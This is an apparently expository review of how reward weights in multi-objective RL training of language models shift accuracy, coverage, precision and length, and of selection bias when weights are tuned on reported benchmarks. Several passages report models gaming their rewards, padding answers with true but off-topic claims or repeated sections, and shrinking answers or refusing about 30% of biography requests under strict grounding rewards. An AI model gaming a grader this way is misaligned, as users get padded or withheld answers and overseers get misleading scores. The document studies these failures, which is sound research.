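Researchers trained small models on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, clarity and conciseness. Under the same training procedure, GRPO with fixed, equal weights, the objectives interfered with each other in Qwen2.5-1.5B but not in Qwen3-1.7B, a slightly larger model from the next generation. With a simpler algorithm, REINFORCE, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B peaked at about 0.50 and then fell to 0.36, while its answers shrank from 989 tokens to 113. The same model trained on accuracy alone finished at 0.535, so most of the decline came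 from combining the objectives.

One summarization experiment gave equal weight to three rewards. Coverage was the share of the reference summary that the generated summary matched, faithfulness was the share of the generated summary that matched the reference, and the third reward favored short summaries. Faithfulness rose from 0.155 to 0.794, but coverage fell from 0.241 to 0.054 despite its equal weight. By the end of training, the summaries were about four tokens long.

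In other cases a modest change in weights has a large effect. On IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, the team used word count, capped at 150 words, as a stand-in for helpfulness. Raising the helpfulness weight from 0.33 to 0.45 increased the helpfulness score from 0.715 to 0.954. The conciseness score did not fall (0.904 before and 0.923 after), although its weight dropped from 0.33 to 0.25. One likely reason is that the conciseness reward compares each answer with the average length of earlier ones, so the standard changes as the model does.

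The covariance formula explains only some of these results. On IFEval, helpfulness declined under equal weights, and it had by far the weakest covariance with the combined reward. But in the summarization experiment, coverage collapsed even though its average covariance was slightly positive. The formula describes a single small step, and the covariances change during training.

Lu and Jiang used the formula to build COVER, a method that raises an objective's weight whenever its covariance with the update falls below a target. On the mathematics problems, a target of 0.40 raised the final accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B from 0.358 to 0.435, while conciseness fell from 0.959 to 0.859. Targets of 0.15 or less did not help this model. With the 7-billion-parameter version, only a target of 0.10 worked reliably, and results at 0.40 varied widely between runs. COVER also failed to prevent the collapse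 in summarization, where coverage ended at 0.053.

### Weights that change during training

Several other methods adjust the weights during training, each using a different signal. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proposed two in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*. The first multiplies the whole reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2, leaving the developer's relative weights unchanged. The factor is larger when the latest version of the model reaches a combination of validation scores that improves on those found so far.

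Their second method does change the relative weights. For each objective it computes a gradient, the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to improve that objective. It then raises the weight of objectives whose gradients are large and point the same way as the others:

new wᵢ ∝ old wᵢ × exp(η × Iᵢ / μ)

Iᵢ is the inner product of objective i's gradient with the sum of all the gradients, η is a learning rate, and μ controls how cautiously the weights move. The team tested it with Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems, again rewarding accuracy, conciseness and clarity. The weight on conciseness soon fell from a third to about 0.2, and accuracy gained most of the difference. With GRPO, the method matched the best fixed weights on accuracy (0.836) and used 650 tokens per answer instead of 831. (These are averages over the best versions saved during training.)

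In the fixed-weight runs in that comparison, halving the accuracy weight from 0.5 to 0.25 and giving the difference to conciseness and clarity left accuracy at 0.835 and made answers no shorter, at 842 tokens. In a second comparison with a different learning-rate schedule, answers became about 7% shorter and accuracy again hardly changed. Adaptive weights brought limited gains when objectives conflicted, as they did with Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B, whose shorter answers were consistently less accurate.

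SAW, a stage-aware method from He and colleagues, avoids computing separate gradients by setting each weight in proportion to the reward's coefficient of variation, which is its standard deviation divided by its mean. If correctness has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1, while format has a mean and standard deviation of 0.3, the weights are 0.1 and 0.9 respectively. The rationale is that when nearly every answer already earns a reward, the model has little left to learn from it, and the reward's remaining fluctuations are mostly noise. GDPO's normalization can enlarge these fluctuations until they count as much as real differences. SAW thus gives more weight to rewards with a large relative spread, whereas the inverse-deviation weighting used for multi-document summaries gives them less.

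SAW's gains were small. Tool-calling accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points, depending on the model and on whether the team combined SAW with GRPO or GDPO. On summaries of Reddit posts, the score out of 20 rose from 18.20 to 18.80 with GRPO and from 18.80 to 19.07 with GDPO, but the same judge model supplied both the training rewards and the final scores. SAW added less than 3% to training time, compared with 159% to 189% for the gradient-based method.

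Saturation-aware weighting, or SA-MRPO, uses the distance from a perfect score. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, start from GDPO and multiply each weight by a discount:

adjusted weight = w × (1 − s)^γ

Here s is the average reward as a fraction of its possible range, and γ sets the strength of the discount. Suppose length and correctness start with equal weights, and their rewards average 0.99 and 0.45. Correctness then has about 2.7 times the weight of length if γ is 0.25, and about 20 times if γ is 0.75.

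Across three training setups and five mathematics benchmarks, SA-MRPO was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons, but more of its answers exceeded the length limit in 10 of them. Each figure comes from a single training run. In a separate test on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, average accuracy was 47.8% before training, 42.6% with GDPO, 47.4% with SAW and 49.9% with SA-MRPO. SA-MRPO's lead over SAW is uncertain because it compares two runs with three and is close to the variation between runs. SA-MRPO more clearly shortened answers, from an average of 2,212 tokens before training to 856.

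### What the developer still has to choose

None of these methods removes the choice of weights. Each leaves some of it in place and adds settings of its own.

| Method | What drives the adjustment | What the developer still sets |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic weighting, validation version | New best combinations of validation scores | The weights and the formula for the multiplier |
| Dynamic weighting, gradient version | Size and agreement of the objectives' gradients | Starting weights, learning rate and μ |
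| SAW | Standard deviation divided by mean | Any priority weights, and an offset for rewards that can be negative |
| SA-MRPO | Distance from the maximum reward | Starting weights, reward bounds and γ |
| COVER | Covariance with the update | Starting weights, covariance targets and adjustment speed |

These settings can matter as much as the weights. In SA-MRPO, raising γ from 0.25 to 1 increased the correctness reward from 0.476 to 0.540 and lowered the length reward from 0.986 to 0.899, so γ acts as a trade-off weight. The best γ also depended on the setup. Wang and colleagues chose 0.75 for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, while 0.5 gave the highest average accuracy for a 3-billion-parameter model. Lu and colleagues tried four formulas for the multiplier in their validation-based method. In the method's REINFORCE experiments, they trained every configuration, including the baselines,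 three times and reported the fastest-converging run.

SAW has the fewest new settings, but its offset can distort the weighting. Adding a constant to every score raises the mean and so lowers the reward's weight, even though all comparisons between answers stay the same. He and colleagues acknowledge this and let developers multiply in their own priority weights.

Adaptive methods can still be useful because they can move effort away from an objective the model has already learned, which a fixed weight cannot do. But the statistics they use, like the entropy in ENCORE, do not measure importance. Suppose a medical assistant meets a safety requirement in 99% of its answers and a helpfulness requirement in 60%. With equal starting weights and γ at 1, SA-MRPO would give safety one fortieth of the weight of helpfulness, even if the remaining 1% of answers could seriously harm someone. Wang and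 colleagues note that their method does not guarantee that an objective stays at the level it has reached.

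## How weights shift precision, coverage and helpfulness in factual answers

Several teams have trained models to write long factual answers under different rewards or weights and published comparisons of the results. Two opposite failures recur, with some models learning to say very little and others padding their answers with material nobody asked for.

### Adding detail and helpfulness to a precision reward

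Chen and colleagues gave each answer the reward

R = S / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + S) + μ × W

As before, T is the number of claims in the answer and S is the number of supported claims. W is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the untrained model and 0 otherwise. The 1 added to the denominator under S avoids division by zero when an answer makes no claims. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

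The detail term is small because of the logarithm. With λ at 0.01, going from 20 to 40 supported claims adds about 0.007 to the reward, roughly as much as a gain of 0.7 percentage points in precision. With μ at 0.1, winning the comparison adds about as much as a gain of ten percentage points in precision.

Amatya and colleagues point out that the first term also favors longer answers. At 70% precision, it is 0.64 for an answer with 10 claims and 0.68 for one with 40. That difference of about 0.05 is larger than the 0.013 that the detail term adds over the same range when λ is 0.01. Setting λ to 0 therefore still leaves some reward for detail.

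The five trained settings gave these averages over the six benchmarks:

| λ (detail) | μ (helpfulness) | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
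| 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The setting with λ = 0.01 and μ = 0 has the highest precision and the second-highest number of supported claims, but the lowest win rate. Chen and colleagues examined its answers and found general statements that were true but had little to do with the question.

The answer about Leon Wildes that drifted into immigration law shows why this kind of gaming works. Suppose one answer makes 10 claims about Wildes, 6 of them supported, and another makes 30 correct claims, nearly all about immigration law. With λ at 0, the precision term gives the first answer 0.55 and the second 0.97. If the judge prefers only the first answer, a μ of 0.1 raises its score to 0.65, still far behind. Only a μ above 0.42 would reverse the order.

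A helpfulness weight of 0.1 can therefore change which answer gets the higher reward only when the answers have fairly similar precision. That seems to have been enough in these experiments. With λ at 0, adding it raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4%, but lowered precision by 1.6 points and the number of supported claims per answer by one.

The effect of λ on precision depended on μ. Without the helpfulness reward, raising λ from 0 to 0.01 increased precision by 4.8 points, but with that reward, the same change lowered precision by 1.0 point. Raising λ further, from 0.01 to 0.1, added 11.4 supported claims and left precision almost unchanged, but the helpfulness win rate fell by 6.1 points.

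No setting is best on all three measures, and the paper reports results for all five settings, so readers can see what the main model gave up. The results may reflect the selection bias already noted, and the table doesn't show how much they vary between training runs. The main model's win rate was 65.2% on LongFact and 59.8% on biographies, but within three points of 50% on the other four benchmarks.

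Training and evaluation used different graders, which makes it less likely that the model merely learned the quirks of one grader. The fast VeriScore used in training relied on Llama-3.3-70B, whereas the original VeriScore used for evaluation has its own fine-tuned models. The helpfulness judge was the untrained 8-billion-parameter model in training and GPT-4o in evaluation. However, both versions of VeriScore give credit for off-topic claims, so only the GPT-4o win rate could reveal padding, and the study had no human evaluation.

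Amatya and colleagues trained the model once with the helpfulness reward and once without it, and found no measurable difference. The model trained with the full reward made supported but off-topic claims in 36% of its biographies, no more than the other methods that wrote long answers. On general factual instructions, its precision was 62.4%, compared with 61.8% for the untrained model. With off-topic claims removed, its precision was 47.1%, below the untrained model's 49.1%. Their training was much shorter than the original and updated only a small set of added parameters, so the results are limited evidence about the full recipe.

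### Rewards that forbid any unsupported claim

A stricter reward gives credit only if every claim in the answer is supported. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being supported, an answer with 5 claims earns the reward 77% of the time, one with 10 claims 60%, and one with 20 claims 36%, so the easiest way to increase the average reward is to make fewer claims.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, trained two small models with such a reward and subtracted up to 0.2 for answers with little information. Despite this penalty, the answers became shorter. On LongFact, the share of correct claims rose from 89.9% to 97.3% for Qwen3-4B, while the number of claims fell from 22.6 to 14.7. For MiMo-7B, the share rose from 84.7% to 91.2%, and the number fell from 23.3 to 15.9. The trained Qwen model also refused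 about 30% of requests for biographies. The team tried three remedies for the loss of detail, but each had trade-offs.

Most of the same researchers then tested whether a more specific coverage reward would help. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, had two language models draft a checklist for each question and a third merge the drafts. Each checklist separates required points from optional ones. The coverage score C is

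- 0.8 × the share of required points covered, if any are missing;
- 0.8 + 0.2 × the share of optional points covered, once all required points are there.

(If a question has no optional points, covering all the required ones earns 0.8.) G is 1 if the answer contains no unsupported sentence and 0 otherwise, and W is again a win over the untrained model. The team compared five rewards:

- **Grounding only:** G
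- **Proxy:** G + 0.1 × log(1 + S) + 0.1 × W, adapted from Chen and colleagues, with S counting supported sentences
- **Rubric only:** C
- **Grounding and rubric:** 0.5G + 0.5C
- **Mixed:** 0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1W

They trained Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B with each reward on the same 4,000 prompts. In the table, "grounded" is the share of answers with no unsupported sentence. Grounding, coverage and the number of factual sentences are averages over four test sets similar to the training tasks. The last two columns show results on tasks unlike the training tasks. CL-bench tests whether a model can use new information in its prompt, and the writing column gives the win rate against a fixed baseline on creative-writing prompts.

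| Model and reward | Grounded | Coverage | Factual sentences | CL-bench | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 | 12.6% | 20.8% |
| Qwen, grounding only | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 | 9.0% | 10.8% |
| Qwen, proxy | 30.8% | 41.8% | 19.9 | 13.1% | 20.6% |
| Qwen, grounding and rubric | 25.8% | 48.0% | 23.0 | 13.5% | 18.0% |
| Qwen, mixed | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 | 13.6% | 29.2% |
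| Qwen, rubric only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 | 15.9% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek, untrained | 20.6% | 36.4% | 19.4 | 6.4% | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek, grounding only | 51.2% | 16.3% | 8.6 | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek, proxy | 49.6% | 22.3% | 8.9 | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| DeepSeek, grounding and rubric | 49.9% | 45.7% | 17.3 | 7.5% | 2.8% |
| DeepSeek, mixed | 38.2% | 46.1% | 17.8 | 9.5% | 5.8% |
| DeepSeek, rubric only | 14.9% | 52.8% | 34.5 | 9.2% | 5.6% |

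The paper's per-benchmark tables swap DeepSeek's grounding-only and proxy results, so it is unclear which reward produced which row. Both rows show high grounding and low coverage, so the main pattern holds either way.

On the familiar tasks, the grounding-only reward produced the best-supported answers, and the rubric-only reward produced the fullest ones. On the unfamiliar tasks, the ranking by grounding roughly reversed. Grounding-only training cut Qwen's writing win rate by about half, while rubric-only training raised it from 20.8% to 37.6%. A model that has learned to avoid unsupported sentences by writing less is likely to do worse when a task calls for a full answer or a story.

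Only the mixed reward made both models better than their untrained versions at grounding, coverage and both unfamiliar tasks. Some gains are small, such as the rise from 4.6% to 5.8% in DeepSeek's writing win rate. Wang and colleagues added this reward later than the other four, so they may have chosen its weights after seeing the earlier results. They report no other weights for the same three terms, so it is unclear whether 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 are good values.

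The same weights affected the two models very differently. With 0.5 on grounding and 0.5 on the rubric, the share of grounded answers rose by 4.4 points for Qwen and 29.3 points for DeepSeek. Switching to the mixed reward, which keeps the grounding weight at 0.5, raised grounding slightly for Qwen but lowered it by 11.7 points for DeepSeek. The proxy reward made Qwen write more factual sentences and DeepSeek fewer than half as many.

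Qwen's average coverage is also misleading, because one of the four test sets asked for biographies without a source document. The untrained model covered 38.8% of the checklist points there, and all five trained versions covered less than 5%. On the other three sets, coverage fell only from 48.3% to 43.3% with the grounding-only reward and rose to 65.3% with the mixed reward. DeepSeek's coverage fell on all four sets under the two grounding-heavy rewards.

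### Rewards that count only coverage

In *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), models trained only on a rubric reward wrote about twice as many factual sentences as untrained models when answering medical and scientific questions, and more of their answers contained at least one unsupported sentence. The usual rubric reward is the weighted share of criteria that an answer meets. About 90% of the criteria in the training data, RubricHub, require something to be present, and fewer than 9% require something to be absent, so an extra sentence might meet another criterion and rarely lowers the reward.

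After training with this reward, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave medical answers almost four times as long as before. When asked whether allergies cause coughing, it answered, signed off with "Stay well!", and then repeatedly started again with more sections on the same symptoms and drugs.

Their alternative, FORK, divides the answer into units of about one sentence and uses a stricter definition of precision:

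precision = units that are both necessary and correct / all units

A grader decides which units are necessary by matching them to the rubric's criteria. For each criterion, the grader splits one credit equally among the units that help meet it. If three sentences repeat the same advice, each gets a third of a credit, while a sentence that meets two criteria by itself gets two credits. The grader then sets a threshold, and units below it count as unnecessary. FORK combines this precision with coverage using the F-beta formula.

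For example, suppose an answer has 10 sentences, 8 of them necessary and correct, and covers 40% of the rubric, for an F1 of 0.53. If the model adds 30 sentences, of which only 2 are useful, and coverage rises to 50%, precision drops from 80% to 25% and F1 drops to 0.33. A reward based only on coverage would be higher for the longer answer.

| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Length (untrained = 1) | Win rate, medical test set | Win rate, HealthBench |
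|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 22.6% | 46.6% | 1.0 | | |
| Coverage only | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.8 | 3.1% | 7.1% |
| OnlineRubrics | 38.7% | 26.8% | 3.6 | 10.6% | 22.1% |
| Overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 1.5 | 65.4% | 71.6% |
| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5% | 53.2% | 1.5 | 68.0% | 74.1% |

Coverage, precision and length were measured on the medical test set. According to the results table, FORK raised the win rate on that set from 3.1% with the original recall-based reward to 68.0%, and on HealthBench from 7.1% to 74.1%. The paper's abstract gives the starting figures for this comparison as 10.6% and 22.1%, but in the table those belong to OnlineRubrics, a stronger method that adds new criteria during training. A reward based on a grader's overall preference came within three points of FORK's win rate on both tests, though its coverage was lower.

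FORK mostly prevented the decline in accuracy seen in the coverage-only model, but it did not improve accuracy over the untrained model. On a scale from 1 to 7, GPT-5.4 rated the factual correctness of the untrained model's answers at 4.90, FORK's at 4.81 and the coverage-only model's at 3.77. FORK scored clearly higher than the untrained model on completeness (5.73 compared with 4.83) and safety (6.06 compared with 5.46).

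### Small changes, large changes and thresholds

Ryu and colleagues tried three values of β and a plain average of precision and coverage. They report these results on the medical test set:

| Rule | Weight on coverage | Coverage | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.50 | 26.2% | 55.3% | 32.8% |
| β = 1 | 0.50 | 32.5% | 53.2% | 37.5% |
| β = 1.25 | 0.61 | 35.8% | 49.0% | 38.6% |
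| β = 2 | 0.80 | 35.5% | 43.6% | 36.7% |

Raising β from 1 to 1.25 increased coverage by 3.3 points and reduced precision by 4.2 points. Raising it further to 2 reduced precision by another 5.4 points without increasing coverage. With equal weights, the plain average gave 6.3 points less coverage than F1, because gains in precision could make up for missing content.

The paper uses both β = 1 and β = 1.25 for its main results and leaves the search for the best value to future work. The main medical win rates come from β = 1, while the best F1 comes from β = 1.25. For science questions, the paper uses β = 1.25. Compared with the coverage-only reward, this raised the win rate from 38.6% to 61.5% on the science test set and from 16.1% to 67.1% on ResearchQA, a separate benchmark. Coverage fell from 31.4% to 30.4% on the science test set and from 64.4% to 58.9% on ResearchQA.

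*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* covers a wider range of weights. A team at Baidu trained Qwen2.5-14B using three rewards for factual answers. They sampled eight answers to each training question from the model before this training, checked the claims against Wikipedia, and turned the supported ones into a checklist. The first reward is the share of the checklist that a new answer covers. The second is the share it gets right among the checklist facts it addresses. The third is a truthfulness score from a small model that rates every claim. The weights on these three rewards sum to 1, and separate terms handle general quality, format and length.

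| Coverage / checklist precision / truthfulness | LongWiki recall at 32 | LongWiki precision | Factory win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 66.1% | 43.5% | |
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 67.8% | 42.4% | 81.5% |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 69.5% | 49.0% | 79.3% |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 69.2% | 51.2% | 70.3% |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 68.1% | 55.2% | 65.5% |
| 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 43.4% | 67.9% | 22.9% |
| 0, 0, 1 | 36.9% | 72.4% | 15.3% |

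On LongWiki, one of the study's four benchmarks, precision rises with each increase in the truthfulness weight. Recall stays between 67.8% and 69.5% as long as the coverage weight is at least 1/4, then drops to 43.4% when that weight is 0. This pattern is closer to a threshold than to the steady fall the team describes. The team tested no coverage weights between 0 and 1/4, so the drop could begin anywhere in that range.

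The team marks the weights 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 as optimal, based on the benchmarks they report. On LongFact, the setting 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 gave slightly better recall (78.1% compared with 77.6%) and precision (70.6% compared with 70.4%). That setting also had higher win rates on LongFact and Factory. The team's preferred setting did better on LongWiki precision and on FActScore, a test of biographies, where it scored 61.2% compared with 57.5%.

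### Which patterns recur

Rewarding coverage alone led to longer answers and more errors or filler in both *From Refuse to Richness* and the FORK experiments, across three models. The medical model trained on a sum of rubric criteria in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* behaved much the same way. In the Baidu experiments, using the two checklist rewards without the truthfulness score lowered LongWiki precision by only about a point, perhaps because training also penalized length and inaccurate checklist claims.

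The opposite failure, in which answers become shorter or cover less, is common but depends more on the form of the reward. All-or-nothing grounding rewards shortened answers in all four cases, across three models. Chen and colleagues' precision-only setting instead increased the number of supported claims, probably in part because its reward, S / (T + 1), favors longer answers. The Baidu model trained only on truthfulness lost almost half its recall on LongWiki, but its recall on LongFact rose slightly, from 61.4% to 63.3%.

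Giving the neglected objective some weight usually helped more than adjusting that weight further. A helpfulness weight of 0.1 raised the win rate of Chen and colleagues' model above 50%, and any tested coverage weight of 1/4 or more prevented the Baidu model's collapse in recall. These results support including a reward for each objective that matters, but Qwen and DeepSeek responded too differently to the same weights of 0.5 and 0.5 for the numerical values to carry over between models.

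Win rates depend heavily on the judge. When Ryu and colleagues repeated their comparison with a different judge prompt, one variant of FORK went from 20.7% to 88.6% on the same medical test set. FORK itself went from 68.0% to 84.8%, and on HealthBench the overall-preference reward moved slightly ahead of it. FORK still beat the untrained model under the new prompt, but it did not always keep its lead over similar methods. Win rates from different studies are even harder to compare because each study has its own baseline. The Baidu model's rates of about 95% on LongFact are relative to a model without instruction training, whereas Chen and colleagues' 65.2% on the same benchmark is relative to one that already followed instructions.

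## Choosing weights on the benchmark that is then reported

The Baidu team, Chen and colleagues, and Ryu and colleagues all compared their weightings on the benchmarks they report. A score used to choose a setting tends to overstate how good that setting is, even if the team works carefully and honestly. How much it overstates depends mainly on the number of test questions, the number of settings and how much the settings differ.

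### Luck in the winning score

A benchmark score is an estimate, because another 500 questions of the same kind would give a slightly different result. Some sets of questions happen to suit a model, and others happen not to. A team that keeps the highest-scoring setting is therefore more likely to keep one that was lucky with its questions. Selection bias measures this luck:

selection bias = average of (winner's observed score − winner's true score)

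The true score is what the same model would get on an unlimited supply of such questions.

Leaked test questions and reward gaming can also make a score misleading, but in different ways. When test questions leak into the training data, the model may memorize the answers. *Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) cites a science benchmark on which GPT-4 answered 65% of the public physics questions correctly but only 26% of newly generated ones. In reward gaming, the model learns to write answers that score well with the grader but don't help users, like the padded reply about Leon Wildes.

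Unlike leaks and gaming, which change the model during training, selection bias does not change any model. If a team tested twenty equally good models and published the best score, that score would be biased even if the questions were secret and the grader was perfect. Adding test questions reduces this bias, but it does not correct a grader that rewards padding.

### The best of K settings

Suppose a team compares K settings that are all equally good. Each observed score is the true score plus an error that averages zero. The typical size of this error is the standard error s. If each question counts as right or wrong, then

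s = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of right answers and n is the number of questions. If the errors are independent and roughly follow a normal distribution, the best of the K scores exceeds the truth by s × m_K on average. Here m_K is the expected maximum of K independent draws from a standard normal distribution, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It is 0 for one setting, 0.56 for two and 1.87 for twenty.

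In practice the errors are correlated, because all the settings answer the same questions. If the set contains unusually many easy questions, every score goes up. Each error therefore has a part that all the settings share and a part of its own. If any two settings' errors have a correlation of ρ, the shared part has a variance of ρs² and the individual part has a variance of (1 − ρ)s². The shared part averages zero and cannot affect which setting wins. Only the individual part matters, and its standard deviation is s × √(1 − ρ), so

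selection bias = s × √(1 − ρ) × m_K

For 500 prompts and a true score of 70%, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or 2.05 percentage points. The best score among 20 independent settings then exceeds the true score by about 3.8 points on average. If the correlation ρ between settings is 0.8, the excess is 1.7 points. At that correlation, two settings get different results on about 42 of the 500 prompts, compared with 210 if their results are independent.

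| Settings tried | Bias if independent | Bias if ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.2 points | 0.5 points |
| 5 | 2.4 points | 1.1 points |
| 10 | 3.2 points | 1.4 points |
| 20 | 3.8 points | 1.7 points |
| 100 | 5.1 points | 2.3 points |

The bias grows slowly with the number of settings and shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many questions.

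Real settings are rarely all equally good, and true differences reduce the bias. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for this case. Write e for s × √(1 − ρ), and let the settings' true scores have a standard deviation of d. Then

selection bias = e² / √(d² + e²) × m_K

In the example with 20 settings and ρ at 0.8, e is 0.92 points. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the bias falls from 1.7 to 0.7 points, and the winner's true score is about 3.4 points above the average. A search can therefore find a better setting and still overstate how good it is. The bias is largest when the settings are equally good, which is also when picking the wrong one does the least harm.

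### HelpSteer2

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), an influential early example from NVIDIA, trained reward models to rate an answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The team tested these models on the 2,985 tasks in RewardBench, each of which compares two answers. The comparison requires one score per answer, so the team needed weights to combine the five ratings.

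The main text gives this formula:

0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

The team chose these weights because they best separated good answers from bad ones on RewardBench prompts, then used the formula as a reward for training language models. The team's headline result, 92.0% and first place on the RewardBench leaderboard in June 2024, came from a different reward model with different weights. Appendix H lists the weights behind both RewardBench scores and attributes the choice of weights to "a search for optimal weights".

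| Reward model | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.65 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.55 | −0.4 | 88.8% |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 0.3 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.47 | −0.33 | 92.0% |

(The 0.3 is a likely correction. The printed list has "0, 3" at that point, which makes ten numbers for nine attributes, four of them unused.)

The team therefore chose the weights using the benchmark and then reported the model's score on it. ENCORE criticized this kind of search as leakage, but its effect on the score was probably small. Multiplying all five weights by the same positive number changes no ranking, so the search had only four free parameters. At a score of 92%, the standard error over 2,985 tasks is about half a point if all tasks count equally. Different weightings of the same five ratings also agree on most pairs, so their errors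 are highly correlated. If the search was equivalent to picking the best of 100 equally good candidates whose errors have a correlation of 0.9, it would inflate the score by about 0.4 points. The model led ArmoRM, the next best in the comparison, by 1.2 points.

MT Bench is a bigger concern because Wang and colleagues used it to choose among checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training, and also reported it as a main result. One training run alone produced 16 checkpoints. The benchmark has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, and a judge model rates the answers from 1 to 10. The team's best model on MT Bench scored 8.28, compared with 8.16 for Llama 3 70B Instruct, Meta's assistant built on the same base model.

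A lead of 0.12 is small enough for selection to explain. Suppose the questions' ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5. The standard error for 80 questions is then 0.17, and picking the best of 16 equally good checkpoints with ρ at 0.8 adds about 0.13. The same model trailed Llama 3 70B Instruct on the paper's three other benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Best model on MT Bench | Llama 3 70B Instruct |
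|---|---|---|
| MT Bench | 8.28 | 8.16 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.591 | 0.618 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 29.9 | 34.4 |
| Arena Hard | 39.1 | 41.1 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the good MT Bench result to the training method, which they think suits questions with many requirements. They may be right, but choosing checkpoints by MT Bench would produce the same pattern, and these results don't show which explanation is correct. Some newer work avoids this problem. For example, *PragReST* (2026) chose its checkpoints on newly generated examples rather than on the benchmarks it reported.

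### An experiment with 36,000 models

*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that selection bias does little harm. The paper measures the effect of tuning hyperparameters directly on the test set. Hyperparameters are choices that a developer makes before training, such as the learning rate or reward weights.

They used two image benchmarks and three language benchmarks, with eight model architectures on each. For every architecture they repeated the following procedure 30 times:

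1. Draw a new training set, validation set and test set from the same pool of data.
2. Train 30 models with randomly chosen hyperparameters.
3. Pick the model with the best validation score and the model with the best test score.
4. Compare the test scores of these two models.

The design isolates selection bias well. The validation and test sets are the same size and come from the same pool, so choosing on either finds equally good models on average. Any average difference in test score therefore comes from choosing models that happened to score well on the test set.

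The table's third column is the average difference over the eight architectures. The fourth is the difference predicted by s × m_K for 30 independent, equally good settings at the benchmark's average accuracy.

| Benchmark | Test examples | Measured inflation | Predicted if independent and equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D (digit-like signals) | 736 | 1.1 points | 3.7 points |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 11,040 | 0.1 points | 0.5 points |
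| RTE (does one text follow from another?) | 509 | 1.8 points | 4.2 points |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 750 | 1.3 points | 2.7 points |
| CoLA (grammatical sentences) | 1,763 | 0.6 points | 1.8 points |

The measured inflation is a quarter to a half of the predicted amount, as expected when the settings' errors are correlated and some settings are truly better than others. Fregonara and colleagues also tested the chosen CIFAR-10 models on a separate collection of 2,000 similar photographs. The models chosen on the test set averaged 86.12% and those chosen on the validation set averaged 86.16%, so the small advantage of choosing on the test set disappeared.

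Tuning on the test set raised all the scores by similar amounts, so it hardly affected the ranking of the architectures. With scores averaged over the 30 repetitions, the order was the same for both ways of choosing on three benchmarks. On each of MRPC and CoLA, one pair of neighbors swapped places, but the best architecture stayed the same and the swapped pairs' scores were only 0.30 and 0.14 points apart, respectively.

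The researchers also note that the inflation was smaller than the ordinary variation between repetitions in 35 of 40 cases. This is less reassuring than the rankings, because ordinary variation can raise or lower the score and shrinks with averaging over more repetitions, whereas selection bias always raises the score and remains after averaging.

Older studies of heavily reused benchmarks also found little overfitting. In 2018 and 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Fregonara and colleagues report that accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, mostly because the new images differed somewhat from the old ones. Models that did better on the old tests also did better on the new ones. A 2019 meta-analysis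 of competitions on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests, likewise found little overfitting from repeated use of test data.

### Whether the result carries over to reward weights

The rankings stayed stable because every architecture had the same advantage. When Fregonara and colleagues tuned one architecture on the test set and its rivals on the validation set, 18 of the 40 architectures overtook a rival that had been ahead of them. A paper on reward weights can easily contain this unequal comparison, for example if the team tries many weights for its own method but copies the baselines' scores from earlier papers. With 500 prompts and ρ at 0.8, a method with 100 tries gains about 1.2 points more from luck than an equally good method with five.

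A benchmark can also rank architectures reliably without identifying the best hyperparameters for any of them. On MRPC, the model that scored best on the validation set differed from the one that scored best on the test set in about 88% of the repetitions. Likewise, a team may learn from a benchmark that its method works without learning which reward weights are best.

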